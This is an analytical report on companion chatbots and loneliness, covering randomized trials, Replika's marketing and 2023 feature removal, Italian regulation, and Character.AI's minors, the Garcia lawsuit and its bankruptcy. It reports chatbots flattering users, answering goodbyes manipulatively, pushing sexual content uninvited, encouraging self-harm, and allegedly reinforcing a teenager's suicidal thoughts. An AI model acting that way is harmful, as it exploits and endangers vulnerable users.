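Researchers can also test chatbots' effects by taking them away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, using a browser extension to block the websites. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, and the 14-day group also had more in-person contact. Two weeks after the trial, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a further survey.

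Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks rather than for company, and only 3.2% of the conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. The trial suggests that a chatbot could make people lonelier even without offering company, because someone who asks it for a recipe may not call her sister for one. About 8% of the people who gave up AI for two weeks mentioned turning to others for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI.

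These results call for caution because participants knew which group they were in, and people who give up a habit for two weeks may expect to feel better and make plans to see friends. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the 14-day group (14%). People who used AI more each day did not benefit more from stopping, although they should have if it was taking the place of people. Those who had held an account for longer did benefit more. The lasting effect is even harder to explain, because ChatGPT's records showed no significant difference between the groups' use after the trial. The trial was also open only to people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many who were strongly attached to it.

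### Changing how the chatbot behaves

For an operator, the most useful trials are those that vary the chatbot, since that is what an operator controls. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and the University of Oxford ran the most elaborate one. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a language model's internal state toward a particular trait:

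h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's internal state as it writes a reply, v is the direction that corresponds to seeking a relationship, and λ controls its strength. At λ = 1 the chatbot was very warm, simulated emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it was unchanged. Users could not change the chatbot's manner through conversation, although they sometimes can when a developer sets it with written instructions.

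Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a chatbot, ranging from cold to warm, and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. The warm versions still made people about six points sadder when conversations ended, and raised their wish for future AI companionship by about the same amount. They had no detectable effect on emotional health or on a combined measure of loneliness and social contact. The effect on the combined measure was 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.06, so a large benefit or harm is unlikely.

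Attachment peaked at λ = 0.5, since the warmest chatbot put people off. The team estimated that a typical model released in 2025 already behaved as if λ were about 0.3. Ordinary assistants may therefore be fairly close to the level of warmth at which people become most attached.

Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because, over the month, they came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Across all participants, 68% wanted it more and 41% liked it less, so 28% would have shown both changes by chance if the two were unrelated. The randomized comparison is more informative. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the warm chatbot also discussed emotional topics. These are trends in people's ratings, and a clinician would need much more evidence to diagnose dependence.

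The team also randomized the subject of conversation. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. Fang and colleagues had also found personal topics slightly worse for loneliness. The harm in the French trial may therefore have come partly from people spending a month talking about themselves, and operators should be wary of assuming that more intimate conversation does users more good.

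Operators can also adjust how much a chatbot agrees with its users. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them or none at all. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with human contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral version (a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They spent as much time with other people as before, but felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives.

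In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, and 55% chose the sycophantic one as the chatbot they would most like to keep talking to. A company that trains its chatbot on choices like these could therefore unintentionally make users' friends seem less satisfying.

None of these trials both varied how strongly a company had tuned its chatbot for engagement and measured loneliness. Warmth and flattery probably raise engagement, but training for engagement might produce other traits too. Chai's 30-day experiment varied this training but did not measure loneliness. Chai could have added the eight loneliness questions at the start and end at very little cost. With 10,000 people in each group, it could have detected an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations even if only a third of them had answered.

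### Why the results differ

A chatbot can relieve loneliness in the moment and still worsen it over weeks. Suppose a chat lowers Jonas's loneliness by four points every evening. The effect wears off by the next day, and he ends up a tenth of a point lonelier than before because he has again put off calling Piet. Tests before and after each chat will show that he feels less lonely, yet after 30 days he is three points lonelier. De Freitas's week-long experiment was probably too short to detect such a slow change.

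Results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. A chatbot can reduce loneliness more than silence or a video does, but less than contact with a fellow student. For someone planning services for lonely people, phone calls would be a good comparison. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* cites a four-week program in which trained callers phoned people two to five times a week for about ten minutes, and loneliness fell. Such calls cost far more than a chatbot, but if a charity can afford them, showing that a chatbot is better than nothing does not justify using one instead.

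The randomized trials mostly drew on students, paid volunteers or the general adult population, and many of those people had no particular wish for a companion. An average across such a group can hide opposite effects. If a tenth of participants were isolated and became less lonely by 0.5 standard deviations, while everyone else became lonelier by 0.05, the average change would be almost zero. Surveys of companion users reach the people of most interest, but those people chose the product, so they may already have differed from non-users in ways that affect loneliness.

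### Which lonely users seem to gain

The survey by Liu and colleagues describes in the most detail how companion users differ. People who had longer sessions were slightly lonelier, but session length accounted for only about 1% of the variation in loneliness. The link was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for personality, social network and other factors. Problematic use, which includes losing control over the habit and feeling low without the chatbot, remained linked to loneliness. The researchers then sorted people into seven types.

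| Type | Share | Loneliness | Use of chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate users | 23.0% | Low | Often for emotional support, alongside strong friendships |
| Fulfilled dependent users | 18.3% | Below average | Heavy, with much problematic use |
| Lonely light users | 14.6% | High | For support and companionship |
| Lonely moderate users | 13.6% | High | Average amount, with much problematic use |
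| AI-wary light users | 11.9% | Low | Mostly practical |
| Socially challenged frequent users | 10.9% | High | Short sessions, for companionship |
| Disengaged light users | 7.7% | Average | Brief and casual |

These types are rough, because the groups overlapped so much that, by the team's own measure of fit, a typical respondent was slightly closer to another group than to their own. But the survey shows that people with similar habits can be in very different situations. The fulfilled dependent users and the lonely moderate users both scored high for problematic use, yet the first group had adequate social lives, which they said chatbots had improved, while the second were lonely and preferred chatbots to people. An operator that looked only at signs of compulsive use could not tell the two groups apart.

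Users with friends seem to do best, though they might have done as well without the app. Those who have few contacts and want a chatbot for company seem to do worst. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reports a similar pattern from an earlier Stanford study of more than 1,000 Character.AI users, in which companion users with small social networks had poor well-being. Neither survey can show that the chatbot caused the harm, because people with few friends tend to be worse off anyway.

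If chatbots do harm mainly by taking time from other people, the most isolated users might have the least to lose. A housebound man with no visitors has no company to give up, and an hour of feeling heard may be a clear gain for him. Jonas has more to lose, because he could be talking to Piet. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot program in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Such a decline is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because people often sign up when they feel worst and would have improved somewhat anyway.

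To find out whether chatbot company makes people less lonely, researchers would need to recruit isolated people who want a companion and randomly offer them a chatbot, regular calls from a volunteer or a place on a waiting list. The trial should last at least six months and record whom participants see as well as how they feel. Until someone runs such a trial, an operator can honestly tell lonely customers that they will probably feel better after a chat, but it has no good grounds for promising that they will be less lonely by the end of the month.

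## Replika and the sale of companionship to lonely adults

After a close friend died, Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the software company Luka, built a chatbot from his old text messages so that people who missed him could talk to it. Vidler and Middleweek (2026), in *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, report that Replika began as a "digital monument" to him. Luka launched it in 2017 as an app whose companion each user names and shapes. The company now counts more than 42 million registered users, according to Ellerton (2026), in *Are Chatbots Better Partners?*, but De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, put the number of active users at 2.5 million.

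When De Freitas and colleagues wrote, Luka let users chat with Replika for free but charged them to make the companion a partner or spouse, or to talk to it by voice. A subscription cost $19.99 a month, about $70 a year or $300 for life. About half of all users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. The free plan has since become more limited. *Replika AI Companion*, a price guide from December 2026, lists yearly plans at $79.99 and $89.99 and around 100 free messages, which a talkative user could use up on the first evening.

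### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

*AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) reports that three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, complained about Luka in January 2025 to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. They accuse Luka of misrepresenting research on whether the app helps people, making health claims without evidence, and inventing customers for its testimonials. The Tech Justice Law Project also alleges that Luka's advertisements claimed the app resolves loneliness and relationship difficulties, and used real people's social media handles to make the testimonials look genuine.

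The complaint also covers what happens after someone signs up. It alleges that Replika sends users a blurred "romantic" image and offers an upgrade to anyone who taps it, and that Replika also suggests upgrading when a conversation becomes especially emotional or sexual. Some of this timing is natural for a company that charges for romance, since it has to show the price when the conversation turns romantic. But the user did not ask for the blurred image, and if the rest of the allegation is true, Luka has been using the persona to sell upgrades when users are least able to consent freely.

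Luka did not answer Time magazine's requests for comment. Kuyda had earlier answered similar criticisms by telling the Washington Post that "you just can't account for every single possible thing" people say in a chat. That may excuse an odd reply, but not the advertisements and payment screens, which Luka writes itself. The FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had argued the year before that regulators should avoid "creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. Luka was not one of them, and the agency does not seem to have taken any public action on the complaint.

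### Thirty students who said Replika kept them alive

Luka can advertise one striking piece of evidence for Replika's benefits. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. On a standard scale, 90% were lonely and 43% severely so. Thirty students wrote, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One called it "solely responsible for me not taking my own life". Among the other students, 23% said that the app had encouraged contact with people, 8% said that it had replaced some of that contact, and most mentioned neither.

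This testimony deserves weight because people who step back from suicide often know what stopped them. But the companionship may not have been the whole reason. When the team collected its data in late 2021, Replika used some replies scripted by clinical psychologists and referred users who mentioned suicide to a crisis line.

The survey cannot show that Replika prevents suicides overall. It had no group of similar students without the app, and the paper's comparison group was the other 976 Replika users. The participants had also selected themselves by downloading the app, keeping it for a month, and answering an email that offered $20 for a survey of up to an hour. Suppose 100 suicidal students try a companion chatbot. It helps 30, who all keep it. Another 20 feel worse because of it and delete it within two weeks. The other 50 notice no difference, and half of them keep it. A survey of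 people who had used it for a month could reach only the 30 it helped and 25 who noticed no difference, so more than half of those eligible would report a benefit and none would report harm.

Maples and colleagues acknowledge that selection bias calls for further study before anyone draws conclusions. But 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?* describes a post, apparently by Luka, celebrating "Replika's first Stanford study", and podcasts on which Kuyda highlighted the finding about suicide. By then the data were more than two years old and the app had changed considerably. The article also describes users' screenshots of Replika encouraging suicide. The lead researcher also ran an AI education company, though *Author Correction* by Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) names a Stanford institute as the study's funder.

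In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2025), Renwen Zhang and colleagues examined 35,390 excerpts from Replika conversations that users had shared online. They found six kinds of harmful behavior: harassment and violence (the most common), betrayal or control within the relationship, verbal abuse, encouragement of self-harm, misinformation, and invasions of privacy. These excerpts are as unrepresentative as the students, since people tend to share screenshots that shock or amuse them. Neither study can establish how often Replika helps or harms. But it evidently does both, and a company that tells suicidal people only about the help gives them a poor basis for consent.

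### The change of February 2023

In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content through Replika. Luka strengthened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with users for months now answered "let's change the subject". Users on Reddit described feeling rejected and heartbroken, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

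Luka had recently advertised "spicy selfies" and "NSFW pics" on Instagram and TikTok. Kuyda nevertheless told 404 Media that Replika was never meant to be a romantic or erotic partner, which is hard to reconcile with Luka selling "spouse" as a relationship status. Other users had complained that Replika was too sexual. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) cites a study of reviews in Google's app store that found about 800 reports of Replika introducing sexual content uninvited and ignoring requests to stop. All these complaints arose because Luka decided, without asking users, what kind of relationship they would have.

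De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts made on Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023 and used language models to classify their tone.

| | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 (25%) | 141 (38%) |
| Positive posts per day | 24 (26%) | 60 (16%) |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
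| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update, so the removal almost certainly caused the reaction. Two of the researchers also read 100 posts that the software had classed as sad. In 60, users tied their sadness to changes in the companion, and in 40 they described having lost it altogether. But posts about refunds outnumbered posts about mental health five to one, so many people were reacting partly because they felt cheated as customers. Most users never post on the forums, so the posts are weak evidence of how they reacted.

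In a separate survey, the team asked 120 users to imagine permanently losing various things. They expected to mourn their Replika (64 out of 100) more than a favorite brand (47) but less than a pet (75). They expected to be about as disappointed to lose a favorite app as their Replika, but to mourn the app less, which suggests that mourning meant something other than annoyance at losing a useful product. Luka had helped recruit these users through its official channels, so they were probably unusually devoted.

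On 24 March Luka let people who had joined before February switch back to the old version. De Freitas and colleagues tested that remedy by asking 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update that left their companion cold and uninterested. Average mourning was 51 out of 100 without an option to switch back and 39 with one, compared with 8 when the companion had not changed. Even though the loss was only imagined, the option reduced mourning by only about a quarter.

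### The closure of Soulmate

Another companion app, Soulmate, shut down in September 2023. Its users had about a week's notice and, according to Do, Yuan and colleagues in *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), no practical help with the transition. For *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024), the communication researcher Jaime Banks collected written answers from 58 users around the time of the closure. Many described it as a death, some metaphorically and some literally, and many tried to recreate their companion on another service. This small sample of volunteers cannot show how typical such grief was.

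Do and colleagues compiled 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which companies closed or altered companions, including OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o. In 20 of them the company gave no adequate notice, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations, a refund or temporary access to the old version. The team searched partly for changes that had angered users, so the list probably exaggerates how badly companies behave.

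For 19 of the cases, the study used 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from the three months before the change and the two weeks after it. The odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 11% on average, though the margin of error includes no change. The software that classified the posts was trained on a suicide support forum, so it may also have flagged talk of a companion's "death" or a moderator's message about crisis lines. Signs of loneliness rose more when companies offered no practical help. Adequate notice made no clear difference to the immediate reaction, but with 19 very different cases the study could easily have missed an effect.

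### What an operator owes attached users

Luka could argue that it owed its users nothing beyond the contract. Software changes constantly, users accept terms that allow this, and an insolvent company cannot keep its servers running. Some changes are also urgent. If a companion begins to encourage self-harm, its operator should stop it the same day, even if users notice a change in its personality. *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans* concludes that little law applies to companions such as Replika if the company fully discloses that they are artificial and they perform as promoted.

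In February 2023, though, Replika withdrew one of its most heavily advertised features. Even if only the contract mattered, someone who had paid $300 in January for lifetime access to its features had a good claim to a refund.

The operator owes more than a refund because it invited people to rely on the product. Luka markets Replika as "always there to listen and to talk", and it earns more as users come to believe this. Others who invite such reliance accept duties when they end it. A therapist closing a practice, for instance, tells patients in advance and helps them find someone else. Luka could also foresee the distress. Vidler and Middleweek found intimate language in half of 14,081 comments from Replika's Reddit forum. Most of the comments were about faults in the app, and all were written before 2021. The keyword search counted "I love" regardless of what followed, so half is probably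 too high, but anyone at the company who read the forum would have known that users were attached.

Giving notice is the least burdensome part of this duty. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when they knew beforehand that an AI interaction would end, particularly if they were strongly attached. The Italian order was urgent but concerned only people in Italy, so Luka could have complied there at once and given adults elsewhere a month's warning.

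Users should also be able to export their conversations and the companion's description. Inflection, which makes the chatbot Pi, provided export tools when it shifted its focus to business customers. An export cannot include the underlying model, so a companion rebuilt elsewhere may seem like an impostor. But an export lets users decide whether to rebuild the companion, keep the record or delete it, and it costs the operator little.

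A gradual ending is harder to design, because keeping the old version available for a few months gives users time but can encourage false hope. *"Death" of a Chatbot* finds that users who think a change is reversible can get stuck trying to fix the companion, while those who end the relationship themselves find more closure. The operator should therefore set a firm end date, say plainly whether the change is final, and let users choose when to say goodbye before then. Luka did none of this in 2023, and its users spent seven weeks trying to get around the filters and wondering whether their partner would come back.

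A company must set aside money for these duties before it runs out. European travel companies must insure customers' prepayments against their own insolvency, and a companion operator could similarly reserve enough to run its service for a final month. None of these duties obliges a company to keep a companion running forever. They would also help users of services that aren't closing. *Tinged with Heartbreak* (Hollis, 2026) follows an autistic businesswoman who lost her Replika companion of six months when a software update corrupted it. A saved copy of the earlier version might have spared her the loss.

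### Italy's fine and the use of confessions

The Garante's 2023 order also addressed consent, finding that Luka could not rely on a contract to justify processing children's data because minors cannot enter into such a contract. In April 2025 the authority fined the company 5 million euros. It found that Luka had failed to identify a legal basis for its use of people's data, had published an inadequate privacy notice and, at the time of the 2023 order, had no way of checking users' ages, although it claimed to exclude minors.

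European data protection law requires a legal basis for each use of personal data, such as the person's consent, the need to perform a contract with them, or a legitimate interest of the company that the person's rights do not outweigh. The Garante found that until 2 February 2023 Luka had not worked out which basis covered which use.

Unless a companion company separates the ways it uses messages, users cannot agree to the conversation and refuse the other uses. Suppose that Mara tells her companion that she has started drinking alone. The operator has to process that message to answer her, so the contract can cover that use. It does not have to train its next model on her confession or use it to decide when to offer her an upgrade, so each of those uses needs its own justification. Because the confession concerns her health, European law will usually require her explicit consent for them.

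The Garante's fine was a quarter of the 20 million euros it had mentioned in 2023, and came more than two years after the order. The authority also found that Luka's newer age checks still had flaws, and opened a separate inquiry into how the company trains its model.

### Does Replika exploit lonely people?

Muldoon and Parke think that products like Replika exploit lonely people. They borrow the term "cruel optimism" from the literary theorist Lauren Berlant, who used it for an attachment to something that promises a good life but makes that life harder to reach. In their account, a companion app promises connection but makes the user more dependent on something that cannot provide it, so the company can profit by prolonging the loneliness it claims to relieve. They reproduce Replika advertisements that they say target lonely men and people who suffered trauma in childhood. They also stress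 that only the user is vulnerable, because the user confides and grows attached while the company can change the companion at any time. They add that many companions are docile young women who never need anything, which may teach users to expect the same of real partners.

Parts of this go beyond the evidence. The trials had conflicting results on whether chatbots reduce the time people spend with each other, and Muldoon and Parke accept that the dynamics they describe do not affect every user. Subscriptions also give Luka some reason to keep its customers satisfied, although Replika answered 31% of goodbyes with a manipulative reply in the 2025 audit.

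The best defense of Luka is that a willing adult is better off with Replika than without it. Mara knows that it is a machine, pays about 22 cents a day, and has a more bearable evening. Critics who would take it away are not offering her other company. The trials partly support this defense, since people tend to feel better after a chat, but nobody has shown that the benefit lasts.

But even if Mara is better off, Luka may still be exploiting her. In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that a person can gain from a deal, consent to it, and still be exploited. For example, a driver stuck in a snowstorm might pay $1,000 for a tow that normally costs $100. Both sides gain, but the tow company has used the driver's desperation to get terms that nobody with a choice would accept.

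Wertheimer compared the price with what people would pay in a competitive market without such pressure. Replika's price easily passes that test. Muldoon and Parke themselves cite an estimate that companion apps earn about three cents in subscriptions per hour of use. Replika's other terms do worse, because someone with plenty of friends and several equally good apps would hardly accept upgrade offers timed to their worst moments, unexplained uses of their confessions, or a partner whose personality can change overnight. The exploitation lies in these terms, which a lonely person may accept to keep their companion.

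The defense also depends on when one makes the comparison. Suppose we could score how well Mara's life is going.

| Mara's situation | Score |
|---|---|
| Before she tries the app | 50 |
| With the companion | 55 |
| After losing a companion she has grown attached to | 40 |

On the first day, using the app would make her five points better off. A year later, leaving it would make her 15 points worse off. The operator could then worsen its terms until she was at 45, and she would still be better off staying than leaving, though worse off than if she had never started. At every renewal, the company could truthfully say that she was better off with the product than without it. Users' grief in February 2023 suggests that some of them lose a lot by leaving, but nobody has measured that loss well enough to put real numbers in the table.

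Luka has no obligation to offer anyone a companion, so it seems strange to blame it for offering one on imperfect terms. This is a serious puzzle for critics and a good argument against banning the product. It doesn't excuse the terms, because Luka can easily offer better ones and because, unlike a tow company in a snowstorm, it helped to create the need that makes its customers accept them, which in this case is their attachment.

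Stricter rules could still hurt lonely people if they made companions too expensive to run, as a duty to maintain every old version forever might. Giving notice, letting users export their history, asking separately before reusing confessions, and holding back upgrade offers when someone is upset would cost much less. If these measures added five dollars to the yearly price, Mara would pay less than a cent and a half more per day, and she could leave when she wanted and take her history with her.

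## Character.AI, its young users and its bankruptcy sale

Luka claimed to keep minors off Replika, but Character.AI admitted them from the age of 13. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) gives figures that state officials took from a lawsuit by Kentucky. By March 2025, people had opened more than 21.6 million Character.AI accounts in the United States, over 2.1 million of them with a stated age under 18.

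Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had both worked on chatbots at Google, founded Character Technologies in 2021 and opened Character.AI to the public in September 2022. Any user can create a character by supplying a name, a description, a greeting and some sample dialogue, and can publish it for others to talk to. The company's language model generates the character's replies.

Teenagers could use the service for free and find heroes from games and series they already followed. *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026) also mentions celebrities, children's cartoon characters, and characters that could present themselves as therapists and doctors. Much of this is closer to fan fiction than to a relationship, but unlike a friend who writes stories with you, the chatbot is always available. *Character.AI's bankruptcy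 sale and the handling of user chats* (anoni.net community, 2026) reports that a Justice Department official told the bankruptcy court that the service's roughly 12 million monthly users spent an average of about two hours a day on it.

### What teenagers write about relying on chatbots

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied what young people wrote on Reddit about Character.AI, Replika, ChatGPT and a role-play service called Janitor AI. They collected 895,600 posts from 260 forums, searched for terms related to attachment and overuse, and used a language model to pick out posts probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. The model then extracted quotations, and the team discarded any that did not match the original post word for word. Software grouped the remaining 17,053 quotations, from 3,930 posts, by subject. Two of the researchers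 read the groups together and settled on 53 topics.

Some of the accounts describe benefits. One Character.AI user tried different pronouns in a chat because it felt less awkward than with a person. Another practiced romantic conversations and then found the courage to tell a crush how they felt. Others wrote that they could get support at once instead of waiting for an appointment or a parent's permission.

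Posts on the same forums describe users giving up sleep, schoolwork and friends for a chatbot, and a panic attack when the site was down. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, "even though I knew it was not real". Chen and Hiniker had heard about similar guilt from young adults. Users also complained that characters turned sexual unprompted, and one reported that this continued after the user said they were under age.

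The study cannot show how common any of this is. About 44% of the posts dealt with guilt, stigma, trouble at school or loss of control, but the search gave extra weight to posts that combined attachment with distress, and the instructions for extracting quotations gave priority to dependence. Nobody verified the writers' ages either. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model labeled as teenage were labeled correctly, but it missed a quarter of the teenage ones. The team also paraphrased the quotations it published, to make their authors harder to trace, so the wording is partly the researchers' own. (The year-long survey of Character.AI users, which measured well-being directly, found only a tiny link with heavier use.)

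### What a minor can consent to

Capacity to consent depends on the decision as well as the person's age. Since the House of Lords decided *Gillick* in 1985, a child under 16 in England can consent to medical treatment if she fully understands what it involves. The same child may be able to consent to a filling but not to a heart operation.

By that standard, a 14-year-old can probably consent to half an hour of detective fiction with a chatbot. She knows what a story is, and misjudging it will have few consequences. She will find it much harder to judge whether she could still stop after six months of confiding in the detective, or what a company might do with her confessions in ten years. Adults misjudge these things too, but she has less experience and may be deciding when she badly wants someone to talk to. An operator has to prevent sexual role-play with minors, whatever they agree to.

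A parent's permission protects a child less than it seems to. US rules for research on children require a parent's permission and usually the child's own assent, but they also limit the risks a parent may accept for a child who will not benefit. Permission is therefore an additional safeguard and cannot make an unsafe product acceptable. It also has to be informed, and a parent who approves an app full of cartoon characters has not seen what a character made by another user will say to a 15-year-old. Karandeep Anand, then Character.AI's chief executive, told Time in November 2025 that he let his six-year-old daughter use the app on his account while he supervised. Such supervision protects a child far more than permission given in advance, because the parent can stop the conversation.

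Teenagers also need some privacy from their parents. The user who tried out pronouns might not have done so if a parent could have read the chats. An operator could ask parents to approve an account and its time limits without showing them the conversations, and alert them only when a child seems to be in danger.

A ticked age box is weaker still, since it shows only that somebody typed a date. A 13-year-old who claims to be 19 still lacks an adult's judgment, though her lie can make the operator less blameworthy if the operator had no reason to doubt her. Character Technologies had plenty of reason to doubt users' stated ages, because millions of its users said they were minors and its catalog included children's cartoons. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that Kentucky's attorney general accuses the company of a more basic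 failure, not getting verifiable parental consent for children under 13. Kentucky also alleges that the company used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this.

### The Garcia case

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google that October. Google had already hired the founders and licensed the company's technology. As Jones recounts, Garcia alleged that the company had used a manipulative, humanlike chatbot to draw her son into a sexually exploitative relationship and had reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive trade practices.

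The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. It relied on users' right to receive speech, so it did not have to argue that a language model has rights of its own. It also pointed out that courts had rejected similar suits over songs, films and games. The argument is serious because novels and songs deal with suicide, some of them have helped people, and an operator liable for every dark sentence would probably remove dark subjects for adults too.

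Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed in May 2025, though she dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she would not yet hold that the app's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product where her claims concerned its design, such as the failure to confirm users' ages, rather than the ideas it expressed. A judge assumes at this stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish what had happened or why.

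No court will decide that question in Garcia's case. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and other families who had brought similar suits. They did not disclose the terms, and the court dismissed her case in October.

### A chatbot as a defective product

A person suing for negligence has to show that a company was careless. Under strict product liability, they instead have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A design is typically defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative design. Courts differ on which test they use.

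For a companion chatbot, this would give the operator duties that do not depend on what the user agreed to. American sellers generally cannot disclaim liability for injuries from a defective new product, so a warning that "everything characters say is made up" would not be enough. The operator would have to consider everyone who foreseeably uses the service, including children who lie about their age, test how characters respond to someone in crisis, and look for safer designs. Some were clearly feasible, since the company introduced a separate model for under-18s and a notice after an hour of continuous use in December 2024, two months after Garcia sued.

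A chatbot's design is hard to separate from what it expresses. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had become critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms sued its publisher. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use them much like a compass. A chatbot partly resembles both. Its replies are words, like the encyclopedia's, but nobody at the company wrote or approved them, and the design determines which ones a particular child receives.

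Age checks, time limits and a way to report a character are fairly clearly matters of design. A character's declaration of love is harder to classify. If a user writing a role-play asked for it, it looks like fiction. If training made characters declare love to users who had asked for something else, it looks more like a defect, even though it consists of words. Conway's distinction is sensible, but a trial would have required applying it to thousands of messages.

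The settlement leaves open how a family could prove that a chatbot's design caused a death, what responsibility the operator bears for a character that a user wrote, and whether Google would have shared the liability. The trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and no appeals court has reviewed it. The families did not have to spend years settling the law for everyone else, but private settlements let an operator pay for past harm without learning, or telling its competitors, exactly what it had to do differently.

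### The end of open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day, which it planned to reduce gradually. They could still read their old conversations and make videos and images. In *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, Giella quotes the company as calling these changes "extraordinary steps" that were more conservative in many respects than those of its peers.

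The company said it would combine its own age-estimation software with outside verification tools to find minors who had given a false age. Any such system will miss some minors and wrongly flag some adults. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are minors, and half of them admit it. If the software catches 80 of the other 100, it misses 20. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 800 adults, 40 adults have to prove their age. The operator can catch more minors if it accepts flagging more adults, but each of those adults then has to show a face or an identity document to a service they may have chosen for its anonymity. One user in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues left a platform that had asked for a face check, for fear of hackers and of being identified.

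Little is known about what happened to the teenagers who lost access. Namvarpour and colleagues quote one who had used an app to manage their mental health and lost access because they were a minor. Others wanted limits on sexual material but wanted to keep the comfort and creative play, and asked for time to adjust and for alternatives. These accounts come from people upset enough to post. Teenagers who didn't post may have been relieved or moved to another app.

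Character.AI could have learned much more by comparing sleep, mood and time with friends among users a month under 18, who lost open-ended chat, and users a month over 18, who kept it. The two groups are otherwise very similar, so the comparison would have come close to a randomized trial. It would have required only a short survey, though users near the limit who lied about their age would have made the result less clear.

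Even without such evidence, the decision was defensible. Limiting minors' choices for their own good needs less justification than limiting adults', and the company had not shown that it could keep sexual content away from minors while letting them keep the rest. It also gave users four weeks' notice, which was more than Replika's users got in 2023. But teenagers who relied on the app every night also needed another source of support.

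### From the bankruptcy filing to the auction

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It blamed potential litigation, dealings with regulators and the high cost of developing AI entertainment. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) announced that the company wanted to sell or license substantially all its assets. Disney made the opening bid of $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of the company's intellectual property. The deal did not include the app, the brand or users' conversations, so it left open what would happen to them.

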